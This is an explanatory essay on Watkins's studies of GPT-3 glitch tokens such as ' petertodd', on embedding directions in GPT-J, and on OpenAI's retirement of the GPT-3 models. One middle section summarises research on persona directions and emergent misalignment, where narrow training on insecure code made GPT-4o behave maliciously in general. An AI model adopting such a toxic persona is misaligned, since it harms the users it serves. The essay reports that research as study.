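In GPT-J, Watkins found only innocuous tokens near ' petertodd'. After he excluded the glitch tokens that lie close to everything, the nearest neighbour of ' Leilan' was ' Metatron', an angel who fights alongside the character Leilan in *Puzzle & Dragons* fan fiction. This suggests that GPT-J had learned something about the token's source, but the connection is to a particular game rather than to motherhood.

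In a comment on the January 2024 post, a reader described searching for prompts that made GPT-2 most likely to continue with ' petertodd'. The continuations were mostly about Bitcoin, with mentions of proof of work and ' gmaxwell'. Watkins argues that GPT-2 and GPT-J are too small to show the full phenomenon reliably. If he is right, results from those models can't support his hypothesis about GPT-3 either.

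There is better evidence that GPT-J has directions for simpler properties. For *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, Watkins and Joseph Bloom trained classifiers that used directions in the embedding space to predict which letters a token contained. The classifiers for first letters were more than 97% accurate. Moving the embedding of ' broccoli' away from the "first letter B" direction could also make GPT-J give the wrong first letter for the word, which suggests that the model used this information.

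Watkins also found it easy to train classifiers that matched tokens to tarot cards, using labels from GPT-4. This persuaded him that some directions correspond to archetypes. However, he doesn't report the classifiers' accuracy, and a classifier working in 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any 4,000 tokens into any two groups. To judge his claim, we would need to know how well his classifiers did on tokens outside their training data.

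In *Navigating LLM embedding spaces* (May 2024), he tried moving words towards archetypes. For each of 16 tarot cards, he used ChatGPT to help list related tokens and calculated the direction that best matched their embeddings. He then moved ten ordinary words along each direction and asked GPT-J to define the results. In one striking case, moving "laundry" towards the Empress, a card associated with maternal care, changed the definition from "to wash clothes" to "to care for, to cherish, to protect". In another, moving "broccoli" towards the Sun produced a definition about fireworks and then one about a sudden feeling of joy.

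It is difficult to tell how reliable the effect was, because Watkins shows only about 100 of the 160 possible combinations, leaving out those with no obvious connection between the definitions. He also gives no comparison with random directions. His earlier work suggests that this matters, because GPT-J's definitions of random points in the embedding space often involved groups, power and authority. A "transistor" moved towards the Emperor becomes a person with power over others, but this may have little to do with the Emperor. The joyful broccoli is harder to explain this way.

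A commenter noted that the 500 tokens closest to each direction "generally look pretty random to me". Even if the directions are real, the method builds them from words that ChatGPT had already linked to each card. Watkins suspected that characters from Shakespeare or *The Simpsons* would work just as well. The experiment did not test ' petertodd' or ' Leilan'.

### Persona directions

Since then, researchers have found stronger evidence that models represent broad character traits as directions in their activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues instructed models either to show or to avoid a trait, such as evil or a tendency to flatter. They then subtracted the average activations in replies given under instructions to avoid the trait from those in replies given under instructions to show it. Adding the resulting vector for evil made the models' replies more malicious.

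Miles Wang and colleagues found something closer to Watkins's villain in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied why training GPT-4o on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in general. They identified a "toxic persona" direction that responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Pushing the model along this direction increased the bad behaviour, and pushing it the other way reduced it.

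These results make part of the archetype hypothesis more plausible. A language model can learn something like a general villain from its training text, and one direction can have a broad effect on its output. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) give a general method for finding directions for concepts and using them to steer a model, so such directions exist for other concepts too.

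But the studies concern activations inside the models, while Watkins's hypothesis is about token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that directions among embeddings also deserve study and are easier to connect to recognisable concepts, because each embedding belongs to a particular token. Watkins's focus on embeddings was therefore reasonable, but GPT-3 could also have given ' petertodd' its dark associations in later layers, even if the token's embedding was not near a villain direction. The persona studies did not examine glitch tokens, and they give no reason to think that ' Leilan' pointed towards a mother goddess.

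## The appeal for continued access to GPT-3, and what happened to it

Testing the archetype hypothesis on GPT-3 would have needed OpenAI's cooperation. In *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins asked the company to keep the GPT-3 models available for research, even in a limited way. If that was unrealistic, he wrote, having the token embeddings would "still be extremely useful". He would have welcomed the rest of the parameters too, but thought researchers could make some progress without them.

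The embeddings are a small part of GPT-3. In the largest version, they consist of 12,288 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 618 million of the model's 175 billion parameters (roughly 0.35%). Researchers could use them to measure which tokens lie close together and to look for directions among them. But nobody could run the model with the embeddings alone, so collecting new text about ' petertodd' would still require OpenAI to run the models.

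### OpenAI's reasons and the replacement models

OpenAI had said in July 2023 that it was shutting the models down to make better use of its computing capacity and to concentrate on its newer chat interface. That interface takes a conversation as a series of separate messages, whereas the old one took a single block of text to continue. The chat interface had launched in March and already accounted for 97% of the use of GPT models through OpenAI's API, the service that connects other people's programs to its models.

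These are sensible reasons to retire a commercial product. But the announcement doesn't mention research, and we can't tell from the 97% figure what it would have cost to keep some old models running for a few researchers. It could have been expensive, since a model the size of davinci occupies several graphics processors even when hardly anyone is using it. Releasing the embeddings would have avoided this expense.

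OpenAI offered these replacements for the three models Watkins had used:

| Retired model | Replacement |
|---|---|
| davinci | davinci-002 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |

Davinci-002 was not the substitute Watkins needed because its token list differs from GPT-3's, although OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as a replacement for the GPT-3 base models. In *Tokenizers for davinci-002 and babbage-002*, a user of OpenAI's forum sent the model three short texts and checked the token count for each. The count was six for "antidisestablishmentarianism" and seven for "2 + 2 = 4", where GPT-3's list gives five for both. All three counts matched the newer list that GPT-4 uses. OpenAI's tokenizer code, in the copy at Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py*, assigns that list to fine-tuned versions of davinci-002 and to every model whose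 name begins with "gpt-3.5-turbo-".

So neither replacement had a ' petertodd' token, and nobody could have used them to continue the experiments on it. OpenAI also automatically redirected requests for davinci to davinci-002, so anyone who missed the announcement could have kept running an old script after the shutdown without realizing that it was testing a different model with different tokens.

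### Pronounceable nonsense

Watkins named several lines of research that he thought needed GPT-3. One began with the question of how davinci-instruct-beta was able to spell out its "NOTHING IS FAIR" sentence. He gave three models unfinished sentences in the same hyphenated format. When the sentence was "The capital of Canada is", text-davinci-003 generally spelled "Ottawa" correctly. The other two tended to produce long strings that were meaningless but easy to read aloud, such as "ABELLALEENLINERINGLIMBERATERED" (hyphens removed).

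Watkins played some of these through a speech synthesiser, and they reminded him of the invented words in James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. He also read a 1972 study of glossolalia, or speaking in tongues, but found it "a fascinating dead-end". He considered the phenomenon puzzling and perhaps troubling, and wrote that GPT-2, GPT-J and the ChatGPT models could not be used to study it.

A fairly mundane explanation, at least for why the strings are pronounceable, is that English letters follow strong patterns. If a model departs from the spelling of a word but keeps producing letters that often follow the previous few, it will produce a plausible mixture of vowels and consonants.

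GPT-2 also seems to do this. A commenter on the post reports giving GPT-2 XL four examples of spelled-out words, then a new word and its first letter, and getting results such as "BOWARS", "DONER" and "OTRANG". The commenter compared these to the output of a crude method based on pairs or triples of letters. GPT-3's strings were much longer, and Watkins clearly found them stranger, but he doesn't report any measurement that would distinguish them from GPT-2's.

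This work could have continued on other base models. Even davinci-002 might have worked, since the question is about ordinary letters rather than a particular glitch token. Watkins doesn't discuss this option.

### How models learn to spell

The broader question is how a model learns which letters are in its tokens when it reads each token as a single unit. Watkins explains in *The “spelling miracle”* that Google researchers coined that phrase for this ability in 2022, after finding that large enough models could spell almost perfectly without seeing individual letters.

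GPT-3 misspelled ' align' as "ALINE", 'Indeed' as "INDEAD" and 'Memory' as "MEMORI", much as someone might who had only heard the words. Watkins called this a mystery, and his best guess was that the model had learned about sounds from rhyming poetry and song lyrics.

Commenters suggested human spelling mistakes as the explanation instead. People often misspell words phonetically, and a misspelling often breaks a word into smaller tokens. For example, ' Mississippi' is one token in GPT-3, but ' Misissippi' is split into ' Mis', 'iss' and 'ippi'. The two versions appear in similar sentences, so a model could learn from the pieces roughly how to spell the whole word, and also learn people's phonetic mistakes.

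One commenter proposed a direct test, which was to correct the spelling in the training text and see how the model's own spelling changed. This seems like the right experiment, but it requires retraining a model, which neither of Watkins's requests would have made possible. A researcher would do better with a smaller model and a collection of text they could edit.

Watkins and Bloom had already partly answered the question with their classifiers for GPT-J. In *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*, they also predicted a token's first letter by taking 26 directions, one for each letter, and choosing the one with the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding. This method was right for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with about 96.7% when they asked GPT-J for the first letter.

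They then tested whether GPT-J relied on these directions. For a token with embedding $e$ and a first-letter direction $w$, they removed the part of the embedding that lay along $w$:

$$e_\perp = e - \frac{e \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

GPT-J still gave the correct letter for about 94.5% of the tokens they sampled. The directions may still matter, because the correct letter's direction remained the most similar of the 26 for 74.4% of tokens after the subtraction. The subtraction makes that similarity exactly zero, but most embeddings point slightly away from the directions for all the wrong letters, so those similarities are below zero.

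When GPT-J got the first letter wrong, it gave the token's second letter about half the time, which suggests that the subtraction had disturbed something relevant. Pushing embeddings further, as with ' broccoli', reliably changed the answers.

GPT-3's embeddings would have shown whether a larger model that spelled better had similar directions. The comparison would have been useful, but any large open model could provide a similar one. Other researchers have also started to change how models represent spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models that combine each token's usual embedding with a representation of its spelling, taken from up to 16 bytes of its text. Such a model wouldn't have to infer the letters from context. It might also handle rare tokens better, since it would have their spelling even if they hardly appeared in training.

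### Definitions around the centre of the embedding space

The strangest of these projects concerned the empty parts of GPT-J's embedding space. For *Mapping the semantic void*, Watkins chose random points at various distances from the average embedding. He put each one into a prompt as if it were a token and asked GPT-J for a typical definition. The answers changed with distance:

| Distance from the centre | Common definitions |
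|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| About 1, where nearly all the real tokens are | Members of groups, people with power, states of being |
| Just beyond 1 | Religious groups, royalty, holes, animals |
| 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or pointed things, often made of metal, stone or cloth |
| Beyond 500 | Members of a group with something in common |

Watkins thought this could be a crude ontology, a scheme for sorting everything that exists, and found indirect signs of it in GPT-3. When he prompted davinci and davinci-instruct-beta to define glitch tokens, the outputs included "a person who is not a member of a particular group" for ' guiActiveUn' and "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" for ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. Many glitch tokens lie at unusual distances from the centre in GPT-J, so he inferred that some probably do in GPT-3 too.

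The striking similarity between the two models may not have much to do with distance. GPT-J also answers "a person who is a member of a group" when there is nothing between the quotation marks. Models may simply default to phrases like this when prompted to define something they have no information about.

The wording of the prompt also affects the definitions. When Watkins began it with "According to the dictionary", about 90% of the definitions closest to the centre became "to be" or "to become". The layers further out changed less. Some readers thought the explanation might involve layer normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal lists of numbers to a standard size. Watkins found none of the explanations satisfactory.

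Watkins wrote that mapping GPT-3 in the same way would require its embeddings. He would also have needed either the rest of the model's parameters or an interface that accepted invented embeddings, because embeddings alone can't produce definitions and OpenAI's interface accepted only text. With just the embeddings, he could still have checked whether the glitch tokens with these odd definitions lay at unusual distances from the centre.

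This line of research did not depend on GPT-3. In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, Watkins extended the experiments to fifteen other open base models from four families and got many of the same oddly specific definitions. This tests whether the pattern is general much better than adding GPT-3 would have.

### The case for switching to open models

The best argument against the appeal came from a commenter who told Watkins to switch to a good open model, such as Meta's Llama 2 70B. Anyone can download and keep its parameters, so no company can change the model halfway through a project or withdraw it. The commenter thought "begging OpenAI" for more time was unsustainable even if it worked once more, and recalled that OpenAI had already extended researchers' access to some older models.

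Watkins's own experience with the unexplained changes in davinci-instruct-beta supports this. With downloaded parameters, he could have ruled out further training immediately.

The commenter also pointed out that researchers can make their own glitch tokens by adding a token to a model's list and never training it, or by feeding the model random numbers in place of an embedding. They could then study why models fail to repeat such tokens, using hundreds of examples and proper controls.

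But it would not recreate ' petertodd'. An untrained token would have only accidental associations, whereas GPT-3 had probably learned something from a few appearances of ' petertodd' in its training data. The villains, the links with AI and the substitution of ' Leilan' came from GPT-3's training. Llama 2 has a different token list and different training, so there is no reason to expect it to have the same associations.

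Training those associations into another model doesn't help much either. One reader trained GPT-2 XL on about 500 stories that GPT-3.5 had written around Jungian archetypes, and the model began to write cosmic stories about "petertodd" and a duck. Another reader objected that this is what you would expect after training on such stories. It doesn't explain how GPT-3 acquired its associations without them.

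A more useful experiment would add two new tokens to an open model, then train it on a few dozen hostile forum posts containing the first and neutral posts containing the second. If only the first produced demons and tyrants in unrelated stories, this would support Watkins's idea about the online hostility towards Peter Todd. Unlike with GPT-3, the researcher would know exactly which training text contained each token.

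So the commenter was right about most of the research. Watkins wanted GPT-3 because he considered GPT-2 and GPT-J too small, and that reason has also become weaker. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a base model with 405 billion parameters, more than twice the size of GPT-3. Researchers still need GPT-3 only for questions about what GPT-3 itself had learned, including most questions about ' petertodd'.

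### ' davidjl' and newer glitch tokens

One of the original glitch tokens, ' davidjl', outlasted the shutdown because, unlike most of the others, it is also in OpenAI's newer token list. *SmartyHeaderCode* explains that GPT-4 reads ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as five common tokens, ' Solid', 'Gold', 'Mag', 'ik' and 'arp', and has no trouble with them.

Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read ' davidjl' as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably came from davidjl123, a Reddit counter who had made 163,477 posts.

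A commenter on Watkins's post found that GPT-4 often interpreted ' davidjl' as "DALL-E", the name of OpenAI's image generator, and wondered whether glitch tokens could reveal how a model represents itself. More likely, GPT-4 had partial information about the token's spelling, since "DALL-E" shares several letters with ' davidjl', as do "jndl" and "JDL".

The new list also had its own glitch tokens. Martin Fell described many of them in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens* in May 2023. One is ' ForCanBeConverted', which the models tend to treat as an ordinary word that changes with the context and could become "impossible" or "innovate" in requests for stories. A commenter who tried it found its behaviour less interesting and varied than that of GPT-3's glitch tokens, and suspected that training the models to be inoffensive had made them less creative.

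Research on glitch tokens has continued since Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp*, including the work on DeepSeek's models. LessWrong's *glitch tokens* page also lists a June 2024 post by Sean Osier, who says in its title that language models universally learn a feature representing how rare a token is. If GPT-3 had such a feature, it might help explain why the model so often replaced one glitch token with another, since they would all be rare.

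### What had happened by December 2026

OpenAI has not publicly released GPT-3's parameters or embeddings, or reopened the retired models to researchers. Sam Altman did tell OpenAI's board in October 2022 that he wanted to release a model with "the approximate capability of GPT-3", which he thought would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models. His email became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and is quoted in Willison (2026). But the model would have been new, and it might not have learned anything similar about ' petertodd', even with the same token list.

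OpenAI has since scheduled the replacements for shutdown too. Its *Deprecations* page set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, its smaller counterpart babbage-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The page recommended gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini instead, neither of which is a base model. GPT-4, which has the ' davidjl' glitch, was due to be shut down on 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer listed any of these models among its upcoming shutdowns, so they have presumably been shut down.

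OpenAI says that developers may "in some cases" be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It doesn't say which models qualify, and directs enquiries to its sales team. This option is probably more useful to a large business than to an independent researcher.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further and committed to preserving the parameters of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It listed the loss of research on older models among the drawbacks of retiring them. But it did not promise to keep every model available, because the cost of running them grows with their number. Under a policy like this, GPT-3 would be safe from deletion, but Watkins would still have had to ask for access.
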